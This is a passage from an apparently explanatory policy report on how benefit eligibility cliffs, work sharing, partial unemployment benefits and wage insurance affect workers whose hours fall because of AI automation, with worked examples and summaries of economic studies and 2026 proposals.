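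The plan could instead credit earnings to performers who lose work, as it has done after a strike. SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *Summary of Material Modifications* (2026) describes an earnings credit for members whose income fell because of the video game strike. During the 2023 actors' strike, the plan extended coverage for members who had earned at least $22,000, according to Michigan Public (2023). Doing the same for AI would be harder, because a strike has known dates and affects everyone under the same contract. When a producer uses a synthetic performer, dozens of actors might otherwise have got the part, and the plan's administrators would have no way of knowing which one to credit.

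## How workers and employers adjust around a cliff

An actor who earns $28,080 in a year is one job short of qualifying for the union's health plan in 2027, and a clerk who works 29 hours a week is one hour short of full-time status. Research on taxes and benefits finds that most employees don't adjust, even where a small change would leave them clearly better off. Cliffs would do little harm if people could easily close such small gaps. Self-employed people respond more, partly by changing the income they report. Employers also affect the results because they decide which hours to offer.

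### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is an unusual concentration of people just to one side of a threshold. To measure it, economists count the people in narrow income bands and estimate how many each band would contain if the threshold did not exist. They usually make this estimate by fitting a smooth curve to the bands farther from the threshold. The difference between the actual and estimated numbers measures the bunching.

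Emmanuel Saez showed in 2010 how to infer people's responsiveness from this surplus. His method applies to what economists call a kink, where the tax rate on each extra dollar rises but nobody loses money by earning more. Adam, Browne and colleagues (2020), in *Frictions and taxpayer responses*, a study of British tax thresholds, give the formula as:

e = (Δz ÷ k) × (1 − t₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

Here k is the income at the kink, t₁ and t₂ are the tax rates below and above it, and Δz is the largest cut in income that anyone makes to reach it. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%.

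Suppose the tax rate rises from 20% to 40% at $20,000, and the curve predicts 100 people in each $100 band. If there are 500 more people at the kink than predicted, they must have come from the five bands just above it, so Δz is $500. The elasticity is then (500 ÷ 20,000) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 0.1.

Kleven and Waseem's method for cliffs also uses the people who stay in the range above a maximum threshold where working less would leave them with more money. These people must face some obstacle, which economists call a friction. They may not know the rule, or their employer may offer only certain shifts.

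For example, if the range is $7,500 wide, researchers might expect 1,000 people in it and find 800, which implies that frictions hold back 80%. If they also find 260 more people than expected below the threshold, those 260 came from the 20% who were free to move. Without frictions, 1,300 people (260 ÷ 0.2) would have moved. At 1,000 people per $7,500, they would have come from as much as $9,750 above the threshold.

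This step does not work at a minimum threshold, because no range there is strictly worse for the worker. Someone who stays at 19 hours when a benefit starts at 20 may value the free hour, or may have asked to work the extra hour and been refused. Income data are the same in both cases.

The estimates also depend heavily on how many people researchers would expect to find near the threshold if it did not exist. *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises a critique by Blomquist and others, who showed that incomes from a single year cannot separate bunching from a bulge that would exist without the threshold. Researchers have to make an assumption about the shape of the income distribution or find a time or place where the threshold did not apply.

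### How many employees respond

Britain had a cliff at the bottom of its payroll tax from 1975 to 1999. Once an employee's pay passed a lower limit, National Insurance contributions were due on all of it, including the part below the limit. In the early 1980s this cost the employee 9% of pay and the employer another 10.45%. Later reforms reduced the employee's charge to 5% and then 2%.

Adam and colleagues studied this limit with a compulsory survey in which employers reported the pay and hours of about 165,000 employees a year. They estimate that frictions kept 84% of employees near the limit from adjusting when the charge was 9%, 77% when it was 5% and 86% when it was 2%. Kleven and Waseem estimated about 90% for better-paid employees in Pakistan.

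Nearly all the British employees who responded worked part-time. Staff in shops, hotels and restaurants bunched sharply below the limit, while public employees showed no visible response. Without the limit, those who bunched would typically have worked about 19 hours a week, compared with 17 for people on the same pay who did not bunch. Employees did not bunch at cliffs higher up the pay scale.

Flexible shifts probably explain much of this pattern. A shop can cut two hours from one worker's rota more easily than an insurance company can rewrite a salaried employee's contract. But the survey cannot show whether the worker or the employer asked for the shorter hours, because both saved money by staying below the limit.

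The British charge was also much smaller than an American employer's health insurance contribution, which equals 26% of pay for a worker earning $20 an hour and working 30 hours a week. People have more reason to overcome obstacles when they stand to lose more, so the share who fail to respond could be lower in the United States than in Britain.

### Adjusting income to get a health insurance subsidy

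The ACA's premium tax credit has a cliff at 400% of the federal poverty line and, in states without the Medicaid expansion, another at 100%. People near the upper cliff gain by reporting less income, and people just below the lower one by reporting more.

Heim, Hunter and colleagues (2016), in *Income Responses to the Affordable Care Act*, used tax returns from 2013 and 2014 to study the upper income limit for subsidies. They found clear bunching just below the limit and an elasticity of 0.5, but the overall response was modest, and some taxpayers stayed in the range just above it, where they would have been better off with less income. People responded more if they were eligible for a larger subsidy, received it in advance or paid someone to prepare their tax return. The last result suggests that some people fail to adjust partly because they do not know the rule.

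The range of incomes above the limit that leave a person worse off than staying under it can be wide. Under the 2027 rules, a single person with a $15,000 benchmark plan loses a credit of about $8,480 when their income passes the upper limit. If they keep 70 cents of each extra dollar, they are worse off until their income is about $12,100 above the limit. They can get back under it without working less, for example by contributing to a retirement account that reduces their taxable income. Heim and colleagues found some evidence of both larger deductions and lower earnings.

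The lower income limit for the tax credit is more relevant to someone whose hours have fallen. In 2014, a single person earning $11,400 in a state that had not expanded Medicaid was $270 short of the poverty line. Earning another $270 would have brought a tax credit worth nearly $3,000 on average, according to *Labor Market Effects of the Affordable Care Act* (Kucko, Rinz and Solow, 2018). At the federal minimum wage, that would have taken about 37 more hours of work over the year.

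The researchers had every US income tax return from 2000 to 2015. For each income band, they compared states that expanded Medicaid with states that did not, before and after the premium tax credit began, so they did not have to assume a shape for the income distribution. People with only wage income did not bunch at the poverty line in 2014 or 2015. Self-employed people did, with about 14,000 more tax returns near the line than expected in 2014 and 26,000 more in 2015. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 5 million uninsured adults who were in the coverage gap when the marketplaces opened in October 2013, according to an earlier version of the study (2017).

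Even the self-employed people probably did not work more. Kucko and colleagues linked tax returns to census survey answers about hours and weeks worked, and found no increase in either among those whose earlier incomes would have left them in the gap. They conclude that reported income changed without a change in work. A self-employed person can declare cash they might otherwise have left out, or claim fewer expenses. An employee cannot do this because the employer reports the wage.

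The study may understate the response. It covers only the credit's first two years, when bunching was growing. The government also pays the credit on forecast income, so a person could forecast earnings just above the line, receive the credit and then fall short, without appearing in the surplus. But this offers little reassurance for the Texas worker who earns $20 an hour for 15 hours a week and is $360 below the line, because the workers in the study were in almost the same position and their wages did not move.

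### Whether losing public insurance makes people work more

Studies of changes in Medicaid coverage differ on whether public insurance discourages work. In 2005 Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from its public insurance programme. Garthwaite, Gross and Notowidigdo (2014) found that employment then rose, mainly in jobs of at least 20 hours a week that came with health insurance. Kucko and colleagues describe the effects as substantial. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer Medicaid to some low-income adults. Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) found little difference in employment between the lottery's winners and losers after one year.

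The Oregon study has the stronger design, because the people allowed to apply were chosen at random. The Tennessee study relies on the assumption that employment there would otherwise have changed as it did elsewhere. But the Tennessee study is about people who lost coverage they already had, as happens when an employer cuts someone's hours below a threshold. People may also respond more to losing insurance than to being offered it, especially if they are in the middle of treatment.

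The two studies also covered different people. Many of the adults Tennessee removed could realistically find a job with insurance, while Oregon's lottery was for adults in poverty, who have fewer such jobs open to them. In Arkansas, where people lost Medicaid under the 2018 work requirement, employment did not clearly change either. The Tennessee response therefore seems most likely among workers with a good chance of being hired elsewhere. Fewer people will have that chance if AI reduces demand for the same work at many employers at once.

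### Mistaking a taper for a cliff

People adjust to a threshold as they understand it, and many believe in cliffs that do not exist. In a 2020 survey of 1,131 Americans, 74% agreed that a raise into a higher tax bracket could reduce take-home pay because the higher rate would apply to all their income.

Gelber and colleagues show that this kind of mistake affects how much people work. They studied Social Security's earnings test, which applies to people who claim a retirement pension before full retirement age and keep working. In 2019 it withheld $1 of pension for every $2 earned above $17,640. The test is an unusually mild taper, because the pension later rises to make up for the money withheld.

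In tax records for 31 million people, the researchers found a clear surplus of earners just below the limit from age 62, when people can first claim, and almost no surplus just above it. If benefits tapered off gradually above the limit, people who aimed for it and narrowly missed should end up on both sides. The one-sided pattern suggests that some people thought earning one dollar over the limit would cost them a large part of their pension.

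A second test supports this explanation. People who had earned just over the limit at 61 were about 0.3 percentage points less likely to have any earnings at 63 or 64 than people who had earned just under it. Under a taper, a person who earns a few dollars over the limit loses almost nothing and has no reason to stop work altogether. But a person who thinks the taper is a cliff might stop if their employer won't cut their hours slightly. From the size of the difference, the researchers estimate that 23% to 40% of people misread the rule, and at least 4.5% on their most cautious assumptions.

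The mistake could be costly for an older worker with shrinking hours. Under the 2019 limit, a 63-year-old who earned $15,600 on 15 hours a week and went back to 18 hours would have gained $3,120 in pay and had $540 of pension withheld. A worker who wrongly thought that crossing the limit would halve a $12,000 pension would have expected to lose $6,000 and refused the extra hours.

Mistaking a kink for a cliff can also distort the results of other bunching studies. A cliff gives people a much stronger reason to adjust their earnings than a kink does, so if they bunch at a kink because they think it is a cliff, Saez's formula greatly overestimates how responsive they are to ordinary tax rates.

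### Who sets the hours in German minijobs

A minijob in Germany is a job that pays no more than a set monthly limit, €603 in 2026. The worker pays no income tax and little or nothing in social contributions, but the job does not provide health or unemployment cover of its own. A worker whose pay rises above the limit loses the tax break and gains that cover.

When the limit was €325 a month, workers who earned more owed tax and contributions on their whole wage. If these came to 20%, a person whose pay rose from €325 to €326 would take home about €64 a month less, and would need to earn €406 to get back to €325. Since 2003, contributions have risen gradually above the limit, which makes the cliff smaller.

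German workers bunch sharply at the minijob limit, and the bunching moves when the limit does. The tax break gives workers a reason to stay below the limit, but Tazhitdinova (2020), in *Do Only Tax Incentives Matter?*, concludes from administrative records that workers' preferences cannot fully explain the bunching. The implied elasticities are modest for such a large and well-known tax break, even after allowing for frictions. The outcome depended heavily on which jobs employers offered. If a supermarket advertises only minijobs and full-time posts, someone who wants 20 hours a week may end up in a minijob and appear in the data to have chosen to stay below the limit.

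Increases in the limit provide a more direct test. When the limit rose from €325 to €400 a month in 2003, everyone who had held their earnings at €325 for tax reasons had a reason to earn more. In *The Speed of Earnings Responses to Taxation*, Gudgeon and Trenkle (2024) studied this increase and a later one. They found that frictions delayed the response of more than 38% of these workers by several years, and that people at growing firms adjusted fastest.

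Their explanation is that an employer must have a use for the extra work. At €8 an hour, going from €325 to €400 takes about nine more hours a month. A café with a growing number of customers can easily offer those hours, while one with steady trade would have to take them from another worker. Growing firms may differ in other ways, such as having younger staff or looser schedules, so the comparison is not as clean as an experiment. Still, although the change in the law affected every worker at the old limit at once, how soon they benefited depended partly on their employer's need for labour.

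When an insurer's software has just taken over routine claims, the clerks may badly want to get back above 30 hours a week, but the insurer has no extra work to give them.

### What to expect when AI removes part of a job

Most of these studies test whether a threshold stopped people from earning more or led them to report less. Their elasticities assume that workers can move in the direction they prefer, so they are a poor guide to what happens after an employer cuts hours because of AI. The evidence on frictions is more useful. If most employees cannot make a small change that would give them more money and more free time, few will easily regain hours that their employer no longer needs.

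A worker who falls below a minimum threshold might look for a second job, but many thresholds count only hours worked for one employer. The table shows the position of the $20-an-hour worker who works 15 hours a week at one job and finds another 10 elsewhere at the same rate.

| Threshold | Work that counts | Result with the second job |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours a week for job-based health insurance | Each employer separately | Still too few hours at both |
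| 1,000 hours a year for a 401(k) match, where a plan requires it | Each employer separately | Still too few hours at both |
| Poverty line for the premium tax credit in Texas | All income | Qualifies with $26,000 a year |
| About $5,900 in a quarter for unemployment benefits in Arizona | All insured jobs | Qualifies with $6,500 a quarter |

If workers respond this way, more people who work short weeks should hold two jobs, and total incomes should cluster just above limits such as the poverty line. Hours at the original employer would not change. Someone who mainly needs health insurance would do better to change employers, as people in Tennessee apparently did.

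Employers might instead cut hours further than the software requires, since they have to pay for insurance only if an employee works at least 30 hours. A worker on 28 hours could offer to work 30 for the same total pay, which would lower the hourly rate from $20 to $18.67. The employer would gain 104 hours of work a year, worth $2,080 at the old rate, but would still be about $6,000 worse off after paying for insurance.

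Suppose an insurer has 120 clerks who each work 36 hours a week, and software cuts each clerk's weekly work by one to twelve hours, with ten clerks losing each whole number of hours. The insurer could pay each clerk for the hours that remain, or cut everyone left with 30 or 31 hours to 29.

| Hours a week | Clerks if the insurer pays for the hours that remain | Clerks if it avoids the threshold |
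|---|---|---|
| 32 to 35 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 or 31 | 20 | 0 |
| 29 | 10 | 30 |
| 24 to 28 | 50 | 50 |

In the second case there is a gap above the threshold and a surplus just below it, which is the pattern Kleven and Waseem's method detects. The insurer would have to find 30 hours of work a week elsewhere but would have 20 fewer people to insure.

In the first column, nobody adjusts to the threshold, but half the clerks still fall below 30 hours because of the work they lost. A bunching study of this insurer would correctly find no response, even though 60 people could lose their coverage. Bunching measures how workers and employers react to a cliff, so it does not measure the harm to workers whose hours fall below the threshold for other reasons.

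For most employees, this plain loss is the most likely outcome. Avoidance by employers is most plausible in hourly jobs with flexible shifts, where the British study found the sharpest bunching and research on the 30-hour mandate found the clearest effects. Second jobs should matter more for benefits that count total income, but the wage earners just below the poverty line did not take second jobs to reach it.

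### Data that would separate these cases

To measure these adjustments, researchers would need each person's monthly paid hours at every employer. Income tax records show only earnings, so researchers cannot use them to tell a shorter week from a lower hourly rate, and people round their hours in household surveys. Washington State's unemployment insurance records are more promising because eligibility there depends on hours. A 30-hour week comes to 390 hours a quarter, so if employers are keeping workers under 30 hours, there should be a surplus of workers just below 390. Quarterly totals would miss some of this avoidance, since a worker who alternates between 36 and 24 hours also averages 30.

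Even in good data on hours, a surplus of workers below 30 hours could arise because employers often cut whole days. If many employers take one eight-hour day from a 36-hour week, workers will cluster at 28 hours whether or not a threshold exists. Researchers who compare hours with the usual smooth curve would mistake this cluster for avoidance. Comparing these employers with firms too small for the mandate would help, because small firms also cut whole days but have no penalty to avoid. Hawaii would be another check, since its own insurance rule sets the threshold at 20 hours.

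The most direct evidence that employers are avoiding the threshold would be a cut in paid hours larger than the time the software saved. If a clerk's work falls from 36 hours a week to 31 and paid hours fall to 29, the threshold may explain the last two hours. To find such cuts, researchers would need to know when each employer started using the software and how much work it removed, such as how many claims clerks no longer handle. They would also need to follow workers for at least two years, because an employer's look-back period can delay the loss of insurance, and the employer's resulting saving, for that long.

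Payroll records cannot show what workers wanted, so a survey would have to ask whether they had requested more hours or looked for a second job. ASPE has run a survey experiment on how low-income workers offered higher pay weigh lost benefits, the difficulty of getting them back and the risk of losing a job. The same method could measure how much hourly pay people would give up to stay at 30 hours.

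## Partial unemployment benefits, work sharing and wage insurance

Three kinds of public insurance can replace part of a worker's lost pay while they keep working, even when their employer has no more hours to offer and a second job does not restore lost coverage. Partial unemployment benefits top up the pay of workers who claim individually. Work sharing does the same for a group of workers whose employer has shortened their work weeks instead of dismissing some of them. Wage insurance covers part of the gap between a person's old pay and lower new pay, usually after they have lost one job and found another.

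| Payment | Usual formula |
|---|---|
| Partial unemployment benefit | Weekly benefit − (earnings − disregard) |
| Work sharing | Weekly benefit × share of hours cut |
| Wage insurance | A fixed share × (old pay − new pay), up to a limit |

The weekly benefit is what the state would pay if the person had no work. The disregard is the amount of earnings the state ignores.

### Why partial benefits often pay little

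After a year at 36 hours a week, the worker earning $20 an hour qualifies for a weekly benefit of $360. If the employer cuts the week to 18 hours, the worker still earns $360. Suppose the state ignores the first $50 of those earnings and subtracts the other $310 from the benefit. The worker then receives $50 in benefits after losing $360 in pay. Whenever a state replaces half of someone's old pay and the employer cuts half of their hours, the remaining pay equals the weekly benefit, so the state pays only the amount of earnings it ignores.

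After a smaller cut in hours, the worker usually gets nothing. Most states pay partial benefits only to people whose earnings are no higher than their weekly benefit, according to NELP's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Partial Benefits Definitions*, a guide to state rules from about 2021. At 28 hours a week the worker earns $560, which is above the $360 weekly benefit. A low maximum benefit excludes even more people. If the maximum were $275, the worker would get nothing even at 15 hours a week, earning $300.

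The earnings cap can also create a new cliff. Hawaii had the highest flat disregard, at $150 a week. With that disregard and the usual cap, the worker would have $510 a week at 18 hours ($360 in pay and $150 in benefit). At 19 hours they would have only their pay of $380, and they would need to work 26 hours to be better off than at 18. Raising the disregard without raising the cap makes this drop larger.

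Idaho avoids the problem by ignoring earnings up to half the weekly benefit and letting people earn up to one and a half times the benefit. For the $20 worker, the benefit tapers to zero at 27 hours a week, the same point at which the cap applies. New York reduces benefits based on hours instead of earnings. It pays the full benefit to people who work up to 10 hours a week, 75% at 11 to 16 hours, 50% at 17 to 21 and 25% at 22 to 30. The table compares these rules with work sharing.

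| Hours a week | Weekly pay | Typical state, $50 disregard | Idaho | New York | Work sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $560 | $0 | $0 | $90 | $80 |
| 18 | $360 | $50 | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| 15 | $300 | $110 | $240 | $270 | $210 |

In the typical state, the worker's total income is $410 a week at both 15 and 18 hours, so the three extra hours add nothing. New York's scale has small cliffs between its bands. Going from 21 hours to 22 adds $20 in pay but removes $90 in benefit. NELP still prefers this scale because it treats people alike whatever their wage and gives more help to low-paid and part-time workers.

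None of these rules helps someone whose hourly rate falls while their hours stay the same. Under federal guidance, a person counts as partly unemployed only if they have lost hours as well as earnings and are working less than full time. If the insurer keeps its clerk on 36 hours a week and cuts the hourly rate to $15.56, the clerk loses $160 a week and cannot claim benefits for any of that loss.

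### How work sharing treats the same cut

Under work sharing, the state multiplies the weekly benefit by the share of hours that the employer has cut. If the employer cuts a worker from 36 hours to 18, a 50% reduction, the worker gets half of the $360 weekly benefit, or $180. A cut from 36 hours to 28 is 22%, so the worker gets $80. The formula has no earnings cap, so the worker loses $20 in pay and gains $10 in benefits for each hour cut.

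Federal law limits the scheme to cuts in hours of 10% to 60%, and states can set a lower maximum. A 36-hour week could therefore fall to anywhere between 32.4 and 14.4 hours. Only an employer can apply, by submitting a plan to the state. Once the state approves the plan, the employer files the claims, and workers need only be available for their normal week, whereas people on ordinary partial benefits generally have to look for other work.

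The Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act of 2012 also requires employers that provide health and pension benefits to certify that people on shorter weeks will receive them on the same terms as if their hours had not changed, or on the same terms as colleagues outside the scheme. The second option lets an employer make the health plan less generous for everyone, but the employer cannot drop the clerks for working fewer than 30 hours. Work sharing therefore removes the cliffs in job-based health insurance and employer pension contributions while the work-sharing plan lasts.

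For the $20 worker, this protection is worth almost as much as the cash benefit. The employer's average health insurance contribution of $8,132 a year comes to $156 a week. Pay and that contribution together came to $876 a week at 36 hours. At 18 hours under work sharing, the worker would have $696, or 79% of the old total. With the typical partial benefit and no employer insurance, they would have $410, or 47%.

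The protection is temporary because states usually cap the total amount a person can claim in a year. A total of $9,360 would cover 26 weeks of full benefits at $360 or 52 weeks of work-sharing benefits at $180. Both kinds of benefit draw on the same total, so a worker who is dismissed after six months of work sharing would have $4,680 left on that claim, enough for 13 weeks of full benefits.

### Why few American employers take part

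NELP counted 27 states with work-sharing schemes, but employers have made little use of them, even in recessions. Germany's scheme supported about six million workers in the spring of 2020. The American schemes never came close to supporting one million, although the US workforce is more than three times as large as Germany's.

The duty to keep paying for insurance is probably part of the reason. The insurer with twelve clerks and a quarter less work would pay $73,188 a year in health premiums if it dismissed three of them, and eventually nothing if it put everyone on 27 hours outside a work-sharing scheme. Under work sharing it would pay $97,584. The state would pay each clerk $90 a week, but the insurer would get none of that money, and its unemployment taxes could rise because of the claims.

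An employer has little reason to accept those costs unless it expects to need all twelve clerks again. So the rule that protects workers who fall below the 30-hour threshold also makes employers less likely to take part when AI has permanently reduced the hours of work they need.

### Evidence on work sharing from Italy and France

European studies of the 2008–09 recession and its aftermath show that work sharing can save jobs. In *Subsidizing labor hoarding in recessions*, Giupponi and Landais (2018) studied an Italian scheme open only to firms above a certain size in certain industries, comparing eligible firms with similar ones that were slightly too small or in the wrong industry. They found that in firms that used the scheme, hours fell sharply while employment rose substantially relative to the comparison firms. Employers had kept workers on shorter weeks instead of dismissing them.

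The benefit to the economy as a whole was much smaller. Giupponi and Landais put their estimates into a model of the labour market and concluded that the scheme had stabilised Italian employment during the recession but brought only small gains in welfare. One reason is that firms with low productivity were more likely to join, so some of the saved jobs were in firms that had poor prospects even after the recession.

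Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2018), in *When Short-Time Work Works*, studied France in the same recession, using local differences in how easily firms could get into the scheme. The scheme saved jobs at a low cost per job in firms whose revenue had fallen steeply, especially those with a lot of debt. It saved none in firms whose revenue had fallen less, because they cut hours at public expense but would have kept their workers anyway.

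The French result suggests that a state should reserve work sharing for employers in serious difficulty, but falling revenue is a poor test of whether AI threatens jobs. An insurer that automates its claims may plan to dismiss a quarter of its clerks while its revenue is steady and its profits are rising, so it would fail a revenue test. Without such a test, the state would have to rely on the employer's claim that it would otherwise have dismissed people, and might subsidise a profitable firm's new software.

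### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance covers people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The main American example was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over could receive up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. The limit was $10,000, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a think tank report. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it no longer accepts new workers.

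Suppose the insurer dismisses the worker earning $20 an hour, who is 55 and soon finds another 36-hour job at $15.56 an hour. Weekly pay falls from $720 to $560. Wage insurance on the old terms would pay half of the $160 gap, which is $80 a week, or $8,320 over two years. The new employer would also have to treat the worker as full-time for health insurance.

If the old employer had cut the worker's rate to $15.56 instead, the loss would be the same but wage insurance would pay nothing, because the worker would not have lost the job. This rule makes sense because if the government paid half of any wage cut, an employer could take $4 an hour off someone's pay knowing that the worker would lose only $2. But the rule leaves a gap in all three kinds of insurance for people who keep their jobs and hours on lower pay.

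### What wage insurance did for older workers

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) provides the best evidence on the effects of wage insurance. It links applications for trade assistance to employment records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Workers under 50 could get training and extended unemployment benefits, while those aged 50 or over could get these and wage insurance. Since people who lose a job at 50 are otherwise much like those who lose one at 49, a sudden difference in outcomes at that age should be due to the insurance.

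Federal disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work and could hide part of the effect of wage insurance. To remove this influence, the researchers measured the same jump at 50 among workers whom the government had denied trade assistance. Those workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the share of people in work by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years after they lost their jobs. The difference faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, which is a large gain compared with the average of $68,630 earned by people who just missed the age limit.

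Most of the extra income came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent nearly four fewer months out of work over the four years. The insurance makes a low-paid job offer more attractive, which gives people reason to search harder and accept offers they might have refused. Hyman and colleagues found no sign of lower wages when eligible workers returned to work and no difference in the quality of the firms that hired them, so the insurance does not appear to have pushed them into worse jobs.

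Supporters had hoped that wage insurance would help workers move from declining industries to growing ones. Most workers in the study did change industry, but those with the insurance were no more likely to do so. People who lose a job at 50 may see less point in starting over than younger workers would.

The government recovered the cost of the scheme because it paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more tax on the extra earnings. This might not hold for a much larger scheme. If millions of people had wage insurance and there were few vacancies, those who found work faster might be taking jobs that others would have filled.

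Earlier trials abroad were less successful. A Canadian experiment covered 75% of lost earnings for two years, but only for people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and most could not find a suitable job in time. A German scheme for workers over 50 required them to apply before starting the new job, and few did. The American programme lacked these barriers, so the weak results may reflect the conditions more than wage insurance itself. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, found that wage insurance and retraining might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

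### If the lost hours never return

Governments designed most of these schemes for temporary slumps, when work sharing keeps a team together until customers come back. If AI has permanently taken over half of a clerk's work, the same payment may keep the clerk in a job that has no future. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* makes a similar point about unemployment insurance as a whole, describing it as built for cyclical shocks and not for a restructuring of the labour market. Giupponi and Landais found evidence of this harm in Italy. When demand stayed low, the scheme significantly slowed workers' moves to better employers, because weak firms were more likely to join it.

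The $20-an-hour worker's choices show how this could happen. On 18 hours without any benefit, the worker earns $360 a week and would gain $200 by moving to a full-time job at $15.56 an hour. With work sharing the worker has $540, so the move would bring only $20 more a week and would mean leaving a familiar workplace. Wage insurance has the opposite effect, because it makes moving more rewarding. If it covered people who left a job after losing half their hours, the worker would have $640 a week in the new job. The old American programme did not cover such people, but the comparison suggests that wage insurance suits a permanent loss of work better than work sharing does.

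The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the loss of work is permanent. An insurer that can handle claims more cheaply may win enough customers to need its clerks full time again, as happens across the economy in Esposito and Zhang's model. A year of work sharing could support some workers until then. It would also spread job losses over a longer period, so fewer people would look for the same kind of work at once.

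A time limit caps the public cost if the hours do not return. At $180 a week, the worker earning $20 an hour uses up the yearly total after 52 weeks, so the cost is at most $9,360. But because the same limit applies to every employer, it will end support for some jobs that would have recovered, while still allowing a full year of payments for some that had no chance of recovering.

Bocconi University, where Giupponi teaches, reports that the two economists propose charging firms part of the program's cost so that those with little hope of recovery would be less inclined to join. The proposal follows from their findings about weak firms, but they had not tested it. The American experience suggests a drawback, since employers there already bear part of the cost through higher taxes and continued health premiums, and very few take part.

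A third answer is to combine short weeks with training. A clerk on 18 hours has half the working week free to learn another job, and the 2012 federal law lets people on work sharing take approved training. The evidence on retraining displaced workers is mixed. A 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, described by Equitable Growth, put the program's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, mostly because people earned less while they trained. A 2018 study by Hyman, which compared workers whose applications had gone to more and less lenient officials, found that those who received assistance gave up about $10,000 in income during training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

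The second study's comparison is more convincing because chance largely determined which official handled each case. Training during a shortened workweek should cost workers less than full-time training, since they keep half their pay. However, the gains in Hyman's study faded over time in states with short training courses, and courses that had to end with a work-sharing plan would often be short.

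The National Employment Law Project cites research from France, Germany, Belgium and Norway in which part-time work combined with benefits helped unemployed people move into permanent, full-time jobs. But these people had lost their jobs and taken part-time work as a way back to full-time work. A clerk whose existing job has been cut to part-time may be less inclined to look for another.

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) suggests preparing for two outcomes. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, governments should insure lost income and help people move between industries. If it leaves many people permanently without work, governments should guarantee an income and put less emphasis on getting people into jobs. The first approach fits partial automation as long as other employers are hiring.

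### What the 2026 proposals would cover

Several organisations published plans in 2026 to protect workers from AI, and more of these plans include wage insurance than work sharing. Equitable Growth supports wage insurance for older workers, for whom it considers further training less worthwhile. For everyone else, it supports combining income support with training.

Equitable Growth draws its main warning from the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance. In the programme's first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications, because workers had to prove that imports caused their job loss. The rules later became looser, but the programme still covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, while competition from China may have eliminated as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Equitable Growth therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers,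 with extra help for those affected by AI and as little paperwork as possible.

Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes temporary federal payments for people over a certain age who take a lower-paid job because of AI, and gives the example of a 56-year-old displaced by automation. Tying the payments to AI would bring back the difficulty of proving why someone lost work.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into four groups: brakes that slow automation, steers that influence how employers use AI, buffers that reduce the harm to workers, and shifts that change the role of paid work. It places unemployment insurance among the buffers and argues that workers may need such support several times in a career. It also recommends that governments consider a shorter standard working week, drawing on four-day-week trials in several countries. A shorter week would help only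 if benefit rules changed too, because everyone working a standard 28-hour week would fall below the present 30-hour threshold.

Also at Brookings, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of a plan to protect workers from AI disruption. Litan has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s.

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a framework in June that matches policies to the unemployment rate. The company recommends wage insurance even at today's rate of about 5%, with temporary, capped government payments to people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. It cites the favourable American study and acknowledges the weaker results from Canada and Germany.

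The framework does not propose work sharing. Its closest measure is a multi-year tax credit for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Anthropic warns that such credits could attract fraud and prop up unproductive firms, citing Giupponi and Landais on the second risk. An employer that kept its clerks on the same tasks for 18 hours a week would not qualify for the credit, and the clerks would not qualify for wage insurance.

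Using the unemployment rate as the main trigger also makes partial automation hard to detect. If every clerk's hours fell from 36 to 18, the rate would not change, because people with any paid work count as employed. Anthropic recognises that pay and job quality can erode while people stay employed. It says governments should also watch underemployment and wages, but does not set a level of either that would trigger more support.

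Anthropic also warns that some temporary measures could make matters worse in a lasting restructuring, because they tie income more closely to employment. Yet for the most severe scenario, it suggests considering wage insurance with higher limits and a longer duration, which would still pay only people who had found a job.

The company earns more when employers use more AI, so it stands to gain from remedies, such as wage insurance, that taxpayers fund and that do not slow adoption. Other parts of its framework run against that interest. The company would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10%, provided they applied to every firm, and it lists a levy on AI use among possible future taxes, though it does not yet endorse one. Whatever the company's interest, the case for wage insurance rests on the study by Hyman and colleagues, which examined people who had lost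 their jobs. No comparable study has tested wage insurance for someone who keeps the same job at half the hours.

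## Policy designs that avoid a sudden loss of coverage

Work sharing and wage insurance replace part of a worker's pay for a limited time, but they leave most eligibility thresholds in place. How much a worker loses by crossing one depends on everything the household receives.

### What the $20 worker has at each stage

The table totals a year's resources for the $20 worker under 2027 rules. The worker lives alone, pays $900 a month for rent and utilities, and puts 6% of pay into a 401(k). The employer matches contributions only if the worker works at least 1,000 hours a year. Nebraska represents the states that expanded Medicaid, and Texas represents those that did not.

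| | 36 hours | 28 hours | 18 hours | 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $37,440 | $29,120 | $18,720 | $15,600 |
| Employer's health contribution | $8,132 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Employer's 401(k) match | $1,123 | $874 | $0 | $0 |
| Food assistance | $0 | $0 | $1,344 | $2,460 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska | $0 | $6,280 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Public insurance, Texas | $0 | $6,280 | $7,600 | $0 |
| **Total, Nebraska** | $46,695 | $36,274 | $28,064 | $26,060 |
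| **Total, Texas** | $46,695 | $36,274 | $27,664 | $18,060 |
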